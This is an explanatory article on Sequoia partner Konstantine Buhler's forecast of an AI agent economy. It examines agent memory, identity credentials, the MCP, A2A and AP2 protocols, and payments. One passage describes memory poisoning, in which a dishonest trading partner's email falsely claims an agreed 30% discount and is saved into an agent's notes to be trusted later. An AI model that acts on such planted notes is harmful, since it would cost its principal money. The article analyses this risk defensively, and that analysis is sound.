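# Konstantine Buhler on persistent identity, memory, protocols and trust for AI agents

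## What does Konstantine Buhler say an agent economy needs?

Konstantine Buhler is a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In May 2025 Buhler predicted that AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, will eventually form their own economy. The agents would trade, make payments and keep track of which other agents are reliable, and people would take part alongside them. Buhler named three technical obstacles. Agents need a persistent identity, shared protocols for communicating, and enough security for strangers to trust each other. In a second talk, in August 2025, Buhler returned to all three and put memory first.

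Buhler studied AI in college and graduate school and mostly backs young companies, according to *Konstantine Buhler*, a profile by Buhler's firm, Sequoia Capital. Some of these companies sell products that an agent economy would need. Ent, which Buhler first backed in 2025, makes software that secures the work of both people and AI systems in an office. XBOW, a holding since 2024, uses AI to attack its customers' software and find weak points before criminals do. Outside Buhler's portfolio, Sequoia has backed two security companies that are joining forces to build a security platform for AI, as a colleague describes in Sequoia Capital's *Cyera and Oasis*. Buhler probably knows the market well, but also has good reason to describe a gap in the technology as an opening for start-ups.

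### Agents and the economy they might form

An agent carries out a whole task, such as arranging a trip, by searching for flights, comparing prices, filling in forms and paying, whereas a chatbot only answers questions one at a time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, who study agents as participants in markets, define them as autonomous software systems that perceive, reason and act in digital environments to achieve goals for a principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. Their definition includes the ability to use tools, make transactions and deal strategically with others, and the researchers expect agents to send and receive money.

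Many of the agents that Sequoia's partners described in May 2025 were more modest. Product Geeks' *Nature doesn't like vacuum*, an account of their keynote, describes two ways companies were making agents dependable. Some tied several steps together and tested the whole rigorously, while others trained an agent from end to end on a single kind of work. The partners saw early signs that agents trained the second way could beat human experts at particular tasks in security and in running computer networks. Such an agent can do its whole job inside one company, without having to negotiate with outsiders.

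According to Product Geeks, Buhler forecasts that groups of cooperating agents will mature into an agent economy, in which agents transfer resources, make transactions, track each other and understand whom to trust. Hamamoto (2026), in *AI at the Frontier*, adds that agents would assess each other's creditworthiness, and puts this five to ten years out. Both report that Buhler expected people to work alongside agents in this economy.

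Computers have exchanged orders and payments automatically for decades. The new element in Buhler's definition is that agents judge their trading partners and act on that judgement. Today a company's staff decide which suppliers are sound, and software then places the orders. In an agent economy, the software would also make at least some of those decisions.

Buhler also predicted that agents and business processes will eventually merge into large collectives that resemble neural networks and remake firms and whole economies. It is hard to know what evidence would support or refute this prediction. The three preconditions are only slightly more concrete.

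### The three preconditions

Sequoia held its third AI Ascent, a one-day meeting for more than 100 founders and researchers, in San Francisco on 2 May 2025. Buhler shared the opening keynote with two other partners, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, and the firm posted the recording five days later as Sequoia Capital's *AI's Trillion-Dollar Opportunity* (2025). The firm's write-up, *AI Ascent 2025* (2025), covers this part only briefly, saying that Buhler described the agent economy and "laid out the technologies we need to get there". Summaries by other people give more detail. They list the same three items in the same order but phrase the reasons differently, so they are reliable for the list but not for his exact wording.

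Buhler's first requirement is persistent identity. According to Product Geeks, this means that an agent needs a lasting personality and understanding of itself, as well as a lasting understanding of the person who uses it. The notes in Coconote's *AI Market and Future Outlook* (2025) give the purpose as continuity and trust. Similarly, in ordinary business, few people keep dealing with a supplier whose manner and terms change from day to day, or who doesn't remember last month's order.

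Buhler's first precondition is "identity," in the unusual sense of an agent staying the same over time, which is closer to what people mean by character. Banks use the word for proof of who a customer is. An agent could have a stable character without being able to prove which agent it is or whom it works for, and even an unforgeable credential would not guarantee that it behaves consistently. A trading partner would want both consistency and proof, but the summaries of the keynote mention only consistency under this heading.

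Buhler treated the problem as unsolved. Product Geeks list true memory and self-learning among the major remaining challenges, and Fighter's World notes in *Key Takeaways from Sequoia AI Ascent 2025* that existing techniques for storing and looking up past information only partly address the problem.

Buhler's next requirement was protocols, which are shared rules for the form and order of messages between systems. Without one, two agents from different makers have no dependable way to deal with each other. Buhler compared what agents need with TCP/IP, the rules by which computers pass data across the internet. He mentioned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced to connect AI applications to tools and data, as a step toward such a protocol. The agents' protocols would have to transfer information, value and trust.

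The last of these, trust, does not fit the comparison well. A message can carry information, and it can move money if there is a payment system behind it, but it can't transfer trust in the same way. An agent can only send evidence, such as a credential or a record of past deals, and the receiver still has to decide how much that evidence is worth. The summaries don't indicate whether Buhler had such evidence in mind, or who would vouch for it.

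Buhler's third precondition was security and trust, which he said matter far more when the parties never meet face to face. In Hamamoto's account, the difficulty is that one agent cannot easily see where another comes from or what it intends. Buhler expected a large industry to grow up around the problem. In Fighter's World's version, security and reputation might play a bigger part in the agent economy than in today's economy.

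Buhler presented these as separate challenges, but trust depends heavily on persistent identity. A good reputation is useful only if the agent still behaves as it did when it earned that reputation, so a software update that changes its behavior makes the record out of date. Trust also depends on shared protocols, since agents from different makers can share a record of conduct only if they agree on how to write it down. Even impressive progress on one of the three could therefore leave two agents unable to do business.

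None of the people who summarised the keynote reports a specification or a test for when a problem counts as solved. They don't report, for example, how long an identity must persist and through what changes, or how much fraud an agent economy could withstand. The internet's protocols, by contrast, are precise enough for engineers to build from and check products against. Buhler offered founders only a general direction, in one part of a shared keynote.

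### How the list changed

The second account, Sequoia Capital's *The $10 Trillion AI Revolution* (2025), is a short video presentation posted less than four months later, on 28 August 2025. According to Sequoia Capital's page of the same title, it was the basis of a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. It is mainly about the pace of change. The first factory system came 67 years after the first steam engine, and the modern assembly line took another 144 years, because a complex system needs specialised parts as well as general-purpose ones before it matures. AI took only 17 years to go from its engine, the first graphics processor in 1999, to its first factory, which the firm dates to 2016. Sequoia expects start-ups to supply the specialised parts now and the rest to follow quickly.

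Buhler then named five areas of opportunity for the next 12 to 18 months: persistent memory, communication protocols, AI voice, AI security and open source (Tonuno, 2025, in *Sequoia Capital*). He included voice because it now sounded good enough and responded quickly enough for work such as dispatching lorries or quoting prices. He included open source because he was worried that freely available models were losing ground to closed ones, and he thought an open future depended on open models staying competitive.

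All three of Buhler's preconditions from May reappear in August, but each has changed. In May, identity was the precondition and memory was the obstacle to it. In August, memory is the precondition, and it has two parts: storing and recalling context over long periods, and a persistent identity, which now means that an agent's style, preferences and habits stay constant. Buhler also said that nobody had found a clear way to scale memory up. The protocols theme keeps MCP as a starting point and has a more everyday example, an agent that shops for its user, but Tonuno's account omits the earlier point about transferring value and trust. Security has expanded to cover everything from the development of AI systems to the protection of their users, and Buhler imagined security agents guarding people and other agents.

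A larger change is that the August version, at least as Tonuno tells it, no longer includes the agent economy. In May the three items were conditions for that economy. In August they are investment areas, alongside voice and open source. The time scale also shrank, from the five to ten years that Hamamoto reports to a window that closes between August 2026 and February 2027. The two versions don't conflict, because investors often fund the parts of a thing years before the thing exists. The shorter window is also the closest Buhler came to naming a date by which to judge the forecast. It is a poor test, because a company that sells memory for agents can do very well while the memory problem stays unsolved, and may do well for that reason.

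The August details call for some caution because Tonuno's account of them contains errors. It renders Rox and XBOW, two of Buhler's own holdings, as "Rocks" and "Expo". It also puts AI's share of the $10 trillion American services market at 0.2% in one place and at about $2 billion, or 0.02%, in another. The five headings are probably right, but fine distinctions in the text beneath them may come from the summary and not from Buhler.

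By 2026 Buhler was making a broader argument. At the next AI Ascent, on 20 April, he said AI will do to cognitive work what the Industrial Revolution did to manual labour, while Huang declared 2026 the year of agents, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). Sequoia Capital's essay *The Cognitive Revolution* makes the same case as Buhler at length. It compares coding agents with the spinning jenny, the machine that began the mechanisation of textiles. It then suggests three candidates for this revolution's automobile, the product around which everything else rearranges itself: science at machine speed, a new way for people to connect and coordinate, and a personal agent that runs its user's life "the way a chief of staff organizes a CEO's".

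This is one of several guesses in the essay, which notes that nobody in 1800 would have predicted the car. The essay does not return to persistent identity, protocols or trust between agents, except to remark that being accountable and being trusted will stay human for longest. Yet a chief of staff is useful largely because he or she remembers the boss's promises, grudges and scheduling rules, so the personal agent described in 2026 would depend on the first precondition from 2025, persistent identity.

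### Consistent agents and the stochastic mindset

Buhler ended this part of the May keynote by saying that people would need a "stochastic mindset". In statistics, "stochastic" describes a process that involves chance. The idea had appeared in January 2025 in *The Stochastic Mindset*, an essay on Sequoia Capital's site that credits the term to Gabriel Hubert, a co-founder of Dust. Dust makes software that office workers use to build their own agents, and Buhler has backed it since 2023.

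Unlike conventional software, systems built on language models can give different outputs for the same input. The essay presents this as a trade in which a worker gives up certainty about how a task will turn out and gains far more leverage, as a manager does when handing a job to a colleague. It warns that the uncertainty will not simply fade as the models improve, because people will keep asking more of them, and that for some uses the outputs may become more variable. In the August talk, the same trade came first in a separate list of five current trends, illustrated by a salesperson with an agent assigned to every client. The salesperson checks a sample of the agents' work and corrects mistakes instead of following each account in person, and may gain a hundredfold or even a thousandfold in leverage.

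This is hard to reconcile with the demand for agents with a persistent identity. Fighter's World reports an example from the keynote in which an AI system may recall a value differently each time someone asks for it. The example is a fair lesson in managing uncertainty, but it also shows a failure of the memory that the first precondition is supposed to secure.

Part of the conflict goes away if only some of an agent's behavior has to stay constant. A good contractor words each email differently but quotes the same price from one day to the next. An agent could likewise vary its phrasing, or its route through a task, while keeping to the facts, its promises and its principal's instructions. It matters a great deal which things may vary and which may not, but Buhler does not seem to have specified this in either talk.

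The other part is harder to remove, because the stochastic mindset is advice for people who manage their own agents. The salesperson can check samples of the agent's work, correct it and, if necessary, switch the agent off, but the customer can't. If the seller's agent promises a discount on Monday and has no record of it by Thursday, the customer bears the uncertainty while the seller keeps the leverage that comes from using an agent.

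## What would give an AI agent a persistent identity and memory?

"Persistent identity" can mean memory of the other party, consistent behavior, or verifiable identity, which is an identifier or credential that lets outsiders check which agent is acting and for whom. Each protects against a different failure. For example, a seller's agent might promise a customer a discount on Monday, but when the customer returns on Thursday, the agent doesn't recognize the deal. The agent may have lost its notes, or it may still have them but interpret them differently. The customer may also have reached another agent on Thursday, possibly one that doesn't work for the seller.

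The summaries of Buhler's keynote cover memory and consistency but not credentials. digidai's blog post *The Speech That Redefined AI's Economic Future* (2025) lists identity verification among the things agents need, but in its own commentary. The post is also unreliable, because it dates MCP's announcement to November 2025, six months after the keynote in which Buhler mentioned MCP.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) draw a similar distinction for the law in *How to Count AIs*. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI system to a human principal, while "thick" identity sorts AI systems into separate, lasting units with stable goals. A court needs only thin identity to fine an agent's owner, but to deter the agent itself, say by confiscating its funds, it would have to know which agent misbehaved. Buhler's persistent identity is closer to thick identity, while most engineering work on credentials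 concerns thin identity.

### Why a model starts each call from nothing

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the application resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, borrows Anthropic's comparison of long-running agents to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive each time with no memory of the last one. Most agent memory consists of notes saved for the agent to read in later sessions.

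The simplest remedy is to send the model more text. A model's context window, the most it can take in at once, can now hold a million tokens (words or parts of words), enough for several novels. The exact wording of a deal remains available as long as it stays in the window. But an agent that works for days will fill even that, and Osmani notes that performance declines well before the limit. Applications therefore summarise older material, which permanently loses detail. For example, a summary might record that the parties agreed terms but omit the price.

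A vector database keeps the text outside the model. Software cuts past conversations into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software converts it too, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the context window, a process called retrieval. Records survive from one session to the next, and an operator can correct or delete a single one, for instance when a customer asks a company to forget them.

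However, similarity doesn't show whether a record is current. Last year's price list matches a question about prices as closely as this year's does. A survey, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), also describes "functional forgetting", in which a record still exists but others outrank it and the agent never sees it. Fetching more passages doesn't reliably solve these problems. In one experiment in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026), accuracy rose from 50.2% to 52.4% as the number of retrieved memories went from one to three, then fell noticeably at five and ten.

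Some coding agents keep ordinary files instead. Rangle (2026), a news digest, describes a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code that gives each helper agent its own directory, which the helper reads when it starts and adds to as it works. People can open these files and see what the agent will rely on. But the agent decides what to write down, and a guess looks much like a fact once it is in the file. If the agent writes down a guess that a buyer will accept late delivery, a later session may treat it as a promise.

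A dishonest trading partner could exploit this by sending an email that begins "as agreed, all our orders carry a 30% discount." The claim has to get into the agent's notes only once. Weeks later, the agent would read the note without the email and see nothing suspicious. Recording the source of each entry would help, but someone would have to maintain those records and decide which sources can change a price.

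The remaining option is to change the model itself. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, who founded the start-up Engram, argue for this in Sequoia's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*. Engram trains an adapter, a small addition to a model's weights, on each team's documents and feedback so the model learns how the team works. Biderman says this can cut the text a model has to process by a factor of 100, though his company sells the product and the figure is for favorable cases. He also concedes that facts that change all the time, such as Monday's price, are hard to imprint in weights.

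Training has other drawbacks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* explains that repeated updates can damage earlier knowledge or turn a passing error into a lasting habit. A single experience is also much harder to find, date or delete after training has spread it across the weights. This is a serious privacy problem for a buyer who wants a supplier's agent to forget the highest price the buyer once admitted they could pay.

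### How well the remedies work

*When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can still find a fact after a lot of unrelated history has accumulated. The researchers took questions about long chat histories from an existing test, LongMemEval, kept the sessions that held each answer, and added up to 400 irrelevant ones. An answer counted as a success only if it was correct and the agent had consulted its memory no more than twice. The tests paired three sizes of Qwen3, an open model, with several memory systems.

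With a memory system called HippoRAG, the success rate fell by 16 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model, even though the answer stayed in the store. With another, LiCoMemory, the largest model's rate fell only from 81.4% to 80.1%, and the middle one's from 78.6% to 78.5%. The smallest model's rate was only 53.5% before the researchers had added anything. With a third system, Mem0, the two larger models usually failed in a different way, by going over the limit of two consultations in about 80% of runs at the largest scale.

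The agent therefore needs a good store, and it also has to search that store well and know when to stop. The best models of late 2026 are far ahead of Qwen3 and would probably score higher. But the test was also easier than real business use in one respect, because Shao and colleagues left out stale and contradictory records, which build up when, for example, a supplier changes its prices every month.

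There is less evidence about consistent behavior. Osmani mentions "weird coherence problems" in agents that have to maintain an identity for weeks, but doesn't measure them. The most relevant results in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* are about whether agents act on what they remember. Models can state that a fact has changed and still answer as though it hadn't. Summaries can keep the facts about a user but lose the preferences that should guide the agent's choices. In some experiments, agents that repeatedly extracted lessons from their experience and fed them back to themselves improved at first, then got steadily worse.

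To test whether memory improves an agent's work, the survey recommends giving the same task to two versions of the agent, one with its accumulated memory and one without, and measuring the difference. A trading partner would also want to know whether the agent honors what it said months earlier.

### Does memory have a scaling law?

In August 2025 Buhler complained that memory had nothing like the scaling laws of model training. A common form of those laws is

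L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's prediction error, N the number of weights, D the amount of training text, and the other terms are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. Error falls smoothly as N and D grow, over a range of many orders of magnitude. A laboratory can therefore estimate what a very expensive run will achieve before paying for it.

Two 2025 papers claim that agents improve predictably as their memory grows. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* derives a law in which more memory lets an agent solve problems faster, and the shortfall from the best possible speed-up shrinks as a power of memory size, assuming the agent makes optimal use of its memory. It adds that an agent that learns as it goes needs more memory by a constant factor, because it must also store facts that have yet to prove useful. *FLEX* reports experimental evidence for a "scaling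 law of experience", in which performance rises predictably as an agent's library of past attempts grows.

Later measurements are more mixed. In *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, accuracy on a question-answering test rose from 37.8% with no stored experience to 52.4% as the pool of past tasks grew to 1,000. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), many agents share a store of past attempts. Success on simulated household chores rose steadily with the size of the store. On website tasks, it dipped when the store was half full, then reached 20.9% with the full store, against 18.2% for agents with no store. The researchers suspect that the half-full store supplied plausible but unhelpful examples. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (November 2026), the gains almost stopped once the store passed a moderate size, while the work of searching it kept increasing.

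Buhler's claim has held up fairly well. More memory often helps, but a curve for one system on one test is far from a formula that predicts the next system's performance, and 1,000 tasks is a narrow range by the standards of model training. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a general law covering experience, storage and computing effort, but illustrates it with synthetic curves. The amount of memory may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a stored record helps only if it is true, current and relevant to the task. *When Should Agents Remember?* similarly finds that the main bottleneck is the quality of what an agent keeps.

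### A price agreed on Monday

Suppose a supplier's agent agrees on Monday to sell a thousand valves at €40 each. On Tuesday the supplier replaces the model that runs the agent. On Wednesday the buyer writes to confirm, and the reply comes from a copy of the agent that the supplier launched to handle extra work. Is the buyer dealing with the same agent?

If sameness means consistent behavior, the answer depends on how the new model handles the old instructions, which the supplier may not know in advance. Wednesday's agent might have all of Monday's files but still bargain harder, or decide that the €40 didn't include delivery. The software company Serval sometimes has to return to an older model because a new one breaks its carefully tuned prompts, according to a podcast description from Sequoia (2026).

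If an agent stays the same by keeping its memory, it matters where the price is stored. The new model can read it in a file or database if the old model wrote it there and the copy has access, but an adapter trained for the old model generally won't work with a different one. The timing of the copy matters too. inferenceengineer points out in *The Agent in the Mirror* that copying an agent produces two agents that share a history up to that moment and then diverge. A copy made on Monday morning, before the deal, would have the agent's earlier knowledge of the buyer but no record of the deal. Worse, two copies that don't share new records could each sell the same thousand valves.

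The newsletter compares this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment in which surgeons transplant the two halves of one person's brain into two bodies, and each resulting person has an equal claim to be the original. The buyer doesn't need to solve that puzzle, because it makes little difference which copy is "really" Monday's agent if the one that answers has the record and keeps to it.

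Under verifiable identity, Wednesday's agent passes if the credential names the supplier but fails if it names a particular model version. The buyer can't tell the two copies apart if they hold the same secret key.

The promise should normally bind the supplier in all of these cases. A business is generally responsible for commitments its representatives make within their authority, and it can't escape a contract by replacing the sales clerk. The outcome is less certain if the agent exceeded its authority and the buyer had reason to know. The buyer also has to show that Monday's agent worked for the supplier, and even an agent with perfect memory would need a credential for that.

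Arbel and colleagues would go further and create "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that people own and AI systems run. Such a corporation could act only by using its digital certificate, so the valve contract would be with the corporation, whichever model was running it. The three scholars expect this to produce stable goals, because AI systems in charge of valuable assets would share control only with systems that have the same goals, and badly organised corporations would run out of money. That may be true in the long run, but it doesn't help a buyer dealing with a badly organised corporation in the meantime.

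### Proving whom an agent works for

Most of the parts needed for verifiable identity already exist. OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, lets the supplier give its agent a token for the order system. The token permits certain actions for a limited time, and the agent never sees a password. A workload identity shows which running program is making a request. The computing platform checks the program and issues it a short-lived certificate, so each copy of an agent can have its own.

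Both work best among systems that already trust the same issuer, so a buyer from outside needs something more portable. A decentralised identifier is a name whose holder uses a secret key to prove control of it. Anyone can look up the matching public key without relying on a central register. The supplier can then sign a credential stating that the agent with this identifier may sell up to €50,000 worth of valves until the end of December. The buyer's software checks the signature, the limit and the date.

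In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a proposed project to show how organisations could apply existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents. The consultation didn't itself set a standard.

Longer chains of agents are harder to handle. Suppose the supplier's agent asks a warehouse's agent to reserve the valves, and the warehouse's agent then books a courier's agent. An extension to OAuth can list everyone earlier in the chain, but under its rules the receiving service must base access decisions only on the current actor and treat the rest as background. IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a report on an expert workshop, describes a wider problem. Today's logins and activity logs are designed on the assumption that an identifiable person is behind each action, but work that passes between agents in several organisations can hide who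 started it. Participants warned of a "traceability crisis".

Agents also make their own decisions, so the courier's agent may receive an instruction that no person ever gave. Even a complete list of who passed the job to whom wouldn't show whether each step stayed within what the supplier wanted. Engineers are working on proofs of authority that carry through a whole chain, but a Meetup event notice still describes one such scheme, Nicola Gallo's Provenance Identity Continuity Protocol, as "emerging".

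Withdrawing authority is no easier. If the supplier discovers on Wednesday that its agent is selling valves at a loss, it can cancel the credential, but this works only if buyers check with the issuer before every deal. These checks slow trade and can give the issuer a record of who trades with whom. Credentials that expire within minutes avoid some of these problems, but an agent on a three-week job needs constant renewals, which offer little protection if they are automatic. The warehouse and the courier may also hold permissions derived from the original one, and the supplier may not have a list of them.

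## What do MCP, A2A and payment protocols supply, and what do they leave out?

Even when a buyer knows whom an agent works for, the two sides need a common way to ask for a price, place an order and pay. Buhler wanted agents' protocols to carry information, value and trust. As of late 2026, agents exchange information through widely used protocols and pay through several competing ones. For trust, they rely mainly on signed records, which show who approved a deal but not whether a stranger will deliver.

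Product Geeks and Fighter's World both mention MCP but not Agent2Agent (A2A), so it is unclear whether Buhler also named A2A, which Google had launched a few weeks before the May keynote. A2A fits the requirement more closely than MCP because it connects agents with each other rather than with tools.

### How an agent reaches its tools

MCP divides the work among programs called hosts, servers and clients. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chatbot. It manages the conversation, works with the model and enforces the user's permissions. A server gives access to something outside the host, such as a shop's catalogue. The host creates a separate client for each server to carry messages between the host and that server.

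Servers mainly offer tools and resources. A tool is an action the model can request, such as searching the catalogue, and a resource is data the host can read, such as a file. To run a search, the client sends the tool's name and the search terms, and the server returns results. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. Under this design, one shop's server receives a rival's price only if the host passes it on.

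The current version dates from 28 July 2026. It removed sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, and any of a company's machines can answer. A server that has to track something, such as a shopping basket, can give the model a reference number to include in later requests. An agent that loses this number can no longer access the basket, which makes the memory problem slightly worse.

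Authorisation is optional in MCP. If a server requires it, MCP uses OAuth, and a separate authorisation server issues a token that works only for that MCP server, as WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) explains. The July version also makes clients check which authorisation server sent a reply, to stop an attacker from passing off one server as another. The token shows that a user gave this software access, but not that the software understood the user's request. Requests also include the client's name, but the client supplies it, so it doesn't prove the client's identity.

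Anthropic no longer controls MCP alone. In December 2025, according to *AI Agent Protocol Wars*, it donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI, Block and others. The release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits, but this overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. More tellingly, the announcement reports that agents now make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries at Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software.

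### How agents deal with each other

A2A connects an agent to another agent, which may need to ask questions or work for hours. Neither has to reveal its memory, its tools or the model it runs on.

The Agentic AI Foundation reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card is a file that describes an agent, including what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with its own number, a history and a current state, such as "working" or "completed". During the task, the agents exchange messages that can contain text, files, links or structured data. An artifact is the result of the task, such as a written quotation. If the shop's agent needs the buyer's choice of colour, it can mark the task as waiting for input and continue once it has an answer.

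A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* also lists support for newer forms of OAuth and for mutual TLS, in which each computer proves its identity to the other. A signature shows who issued a card, but a dishonest shop can sign a card that describes the shop as reliable.

A2A moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) says that more than 150 organisations back A2A, and gives examples of its use. Huawei has adopted it for communication between Celia, its phones' built-in assistant, and the agents inside apps. Tencent is using it to connect WeChat to phone makers' assistants, so that a user can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call. These uses are substantial, but they link large companies that can agree terms in advance,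 while Buhler's economy would also need to work between agents whose owners have never heard of each other.

### Buying a kettle

In Tonuno's account of the August 2025 talk, Buhler's example was an AI that compares prices, places an order and pays. Suppose a user leaves the agent to buy a kettle for at most €60, delivered by Friday. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) handles the checkout, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, handles permission to pay.

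| Step | Protocol |
|---|---|
| The user describes the kettle | None |
| The user signs limits on the purchase | AP2 |
| The agent decides which shops to try | None |
| The agent asks each shop for prices and delivery dates | MCP if the shop offers a search tool, A2A if it has a sales agent |
| The agent compares the answers and chooses | None |
| The shop sends a final, signed checkout | UCP for the checkout, AP2 for the signature |
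| The agent signs for this exact purchase | AP2 |
| The shop and the payment companies check the signatures and limits | AP2 |
| The money moves | A card network or another payment system |
| The shop and its payment processor send receipts | AP2 |
| The kettle arrives broken and the shop refuses a refund | None settles the dispute, though AP2 supplies evidence |

The steps without a protocol mostly require judgement. A2A lets an agent read a shop's card, but the agent first has to find the shop, perhaps through a search engine or a directory whose owner sells high positions. Offers are also hard to compare, because one shop's €54 may include delivery while another's €49 doesn't, and "by Friday" may refer to when the parcel leaves the warehouse rather than when it arrives.

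AP2 is needed because payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, as the protocol's documentation notes. AP2 replaces the click with mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may do. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for the purchase, which goes to the shop, and a payment mandate. The payment mandate goes to the company that holds the user's payment details, the shop's payment processor and, where there is one, the card network.

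Each mandate has an open and a closed form. The open form sets limits, such as a new kettle for up to €60. The agent drafts it, but the user approves it on a screen run by software with no language model. The user therefore sees the actual terms, not the agent's description of them. The open mandate also contains the agent's public key, which ties the permission to that agent.

Once the agent has chosen a kettle, the shop sends it a signed checkout with the item and price. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase. They include a hash of the checkout, which is a short code computed from its text that would change if anyone altered the price. The shop checks that the user approved this agent's key, that the hash matches the checkout it issued, and that the purchase is within the limits. The payment companies run similar checks before releasing money. Under Universal Commerce Protocol's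 *AP2 Mandates*, the checkout mandate contains the whole checkout, including the shop's signature, so neither side can later substitute different terms.

AP2 also gives the user some privacy. It puts the budget in the payment mandate, so the shop doesn't need to know that the user would have paid €60 for a €49 kettle. But AP2 lets one company play several roles, and this protection is weaker if the shop processes its own payments.

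If the user later denies ordering the kettle, the shop can produce the mandates and receipts. These prove that someone with the right key approved certain limits and that the purchase fell within them, but not that the limits matched what the user wanted. The agent wrote the limits, and a hurried user may sign without reading them. Software also has to be able to check the limits. A price ceiling is easy to enforce, but "a good kettle" isn't, so a bad kettle at €59 would pass.

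AP2 sensibly treats the agent as a possible attacker, but one of its safeguards depends partly on the agent following the rules. An agent must not reuse an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected. A shop can't tell by itself whether the agent has already bought a kettle elsewhere with the same mandate. The company that holds the payment details sees more of the user's purchases, so it is better placed to notice the reuse.

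The specification doesn't cover how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another or how to resolve disputes. It is also still changing. According to the documentation of FARIGATE, a tool that checks mandates, version 0.2 replaced the three mandates of the first version, and Google's protocol has since gone to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

### Other ways to pay

OpenAI and Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025. *Protocol Deep Dive* describes it as connecting an AI assistant directly to a merchant's checkout and to a single payment system, Stripe's. The assistant gives the merchant a payment token in place of the user's card number. The protocol is simpler than AP2 for a merchant that already uses Stripe, but it makes the merchant more dependent on one payment company. AP2 isn't tied to a particular means of payment, and a mandate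 could in principle authorise payment by card, bank transfer or digital currency.

Neither design suits an agent paying a fraction of a cent for one weather report. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402 in 2025 for payments like this. The name comes from the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. When the agent requests the report, the server replies with code 402, a price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer in a stablecoin, a digital token whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment and sends the report. Dynamic's *Agentic Report* emphasises that the agent needs no account and receives no invoice, which matters if it makes thousands of purchases an hour. Dynamic sells digital wallet technology, so it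 benefits if such payments spread.

Stablecoin transfers are fast, but they are normally final, whereas a card customer can often get a bank to reverse a payment. If the weather report is made up, the buyer has little recourse. That hardly matters when the report costs a fraction of a cent, but it would matter if the buyer were paying for a thousand valves.

Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* describes x402 and the newer Machine Payments Protocol as options separate from UCP's checkout. Agents will probably keep using different payment protocols for different purchases, much as people use both cards and cash. This works as long as the buyer and seller both support at least one of the same protocols.

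### Bargaining without money

All these protocols assume that agents will use money. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit Krishnan and the economist Alex Imas tested whether agents could do without it. People need money partly because barter requires a double coincidence of wants. A farmer with apples who wants chickens has to find someone who has chickens and wants apples. Agents can search and negotiate far faster than people, so they might find enough matches to make money unnecessary.

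The experiment had equal numbers of agents and goods. Each agent, run by a language model, started with one good and wanted a different one. The agents took one action per round over several rounds and gave their decisions in a fixed data format. An agent succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted.

Krishnan and Imas tried four arrangements. With barter, small groups did well, but in groups of 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the transactions succeeded. A central planner improved this only slightly. The researchers then let agents issue IOUs, but these didn't start to circulate as money, even though the models described this in conversation as the smart thing to do. Finally, they introduced money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers. Every agent then got what it wanted, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

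Barter got harder because the number of pairs rises from one with two agents to 66 with 12. With 12 agents and random wants, the agent that holds the good you want will want yours less than a tenth of the time. Most trades therefore need a chain of three or more agents, in which at least one has to accept a good it doesn't want in order to pass it on.

But the experiment doesn't show that money solved the problem. The last arrangement added both money and an exchange, so either could have made the difference. The planner is a partial check, because it gave the agents a central hub without money, but it may have been bad at planning. In the runs where everyone succeeded, there was a way to give each agent the good it wanted, and a short conventional program with a list of everyone's wants could have found it without money. Kidney exchanges do something similar when they match patients with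 other patients' willing donors, often in long chains.

Money has a stronger advantage when wants change, when goods differ in value or when people won't reveal what they want. The experiment barely tested these conditions, and prices on the exchange never changed in the run with eight agents. The essay's text also omits which models were used and how many times each arrangement ran. The stronger models of late 2026 might barter better.

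The failure of the IOUs is more relevant to Buhler's forecast because the agents could explain the solution but didn't coordinate on it. This suggests that intelligence alone won't lead agents to build the institutions their economy needs. Imas and Krishnan conclude that people will have to design some of them, including standard formats for prices and quotes. Agents don't need to invent money, since they can already use dollars, but they need rules for using it with each other.

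### How far the comparison with TCP/IP goes

Buhler's comparison with TCP/IP helps show how much a shared standard can make possible. IP carries packets of data from one machine to another, and TCP puts them in order and resends any that go missing. Neither checks what the data means or whether the sender is honest, so they deliver a fake invoice as reliably as a real one.

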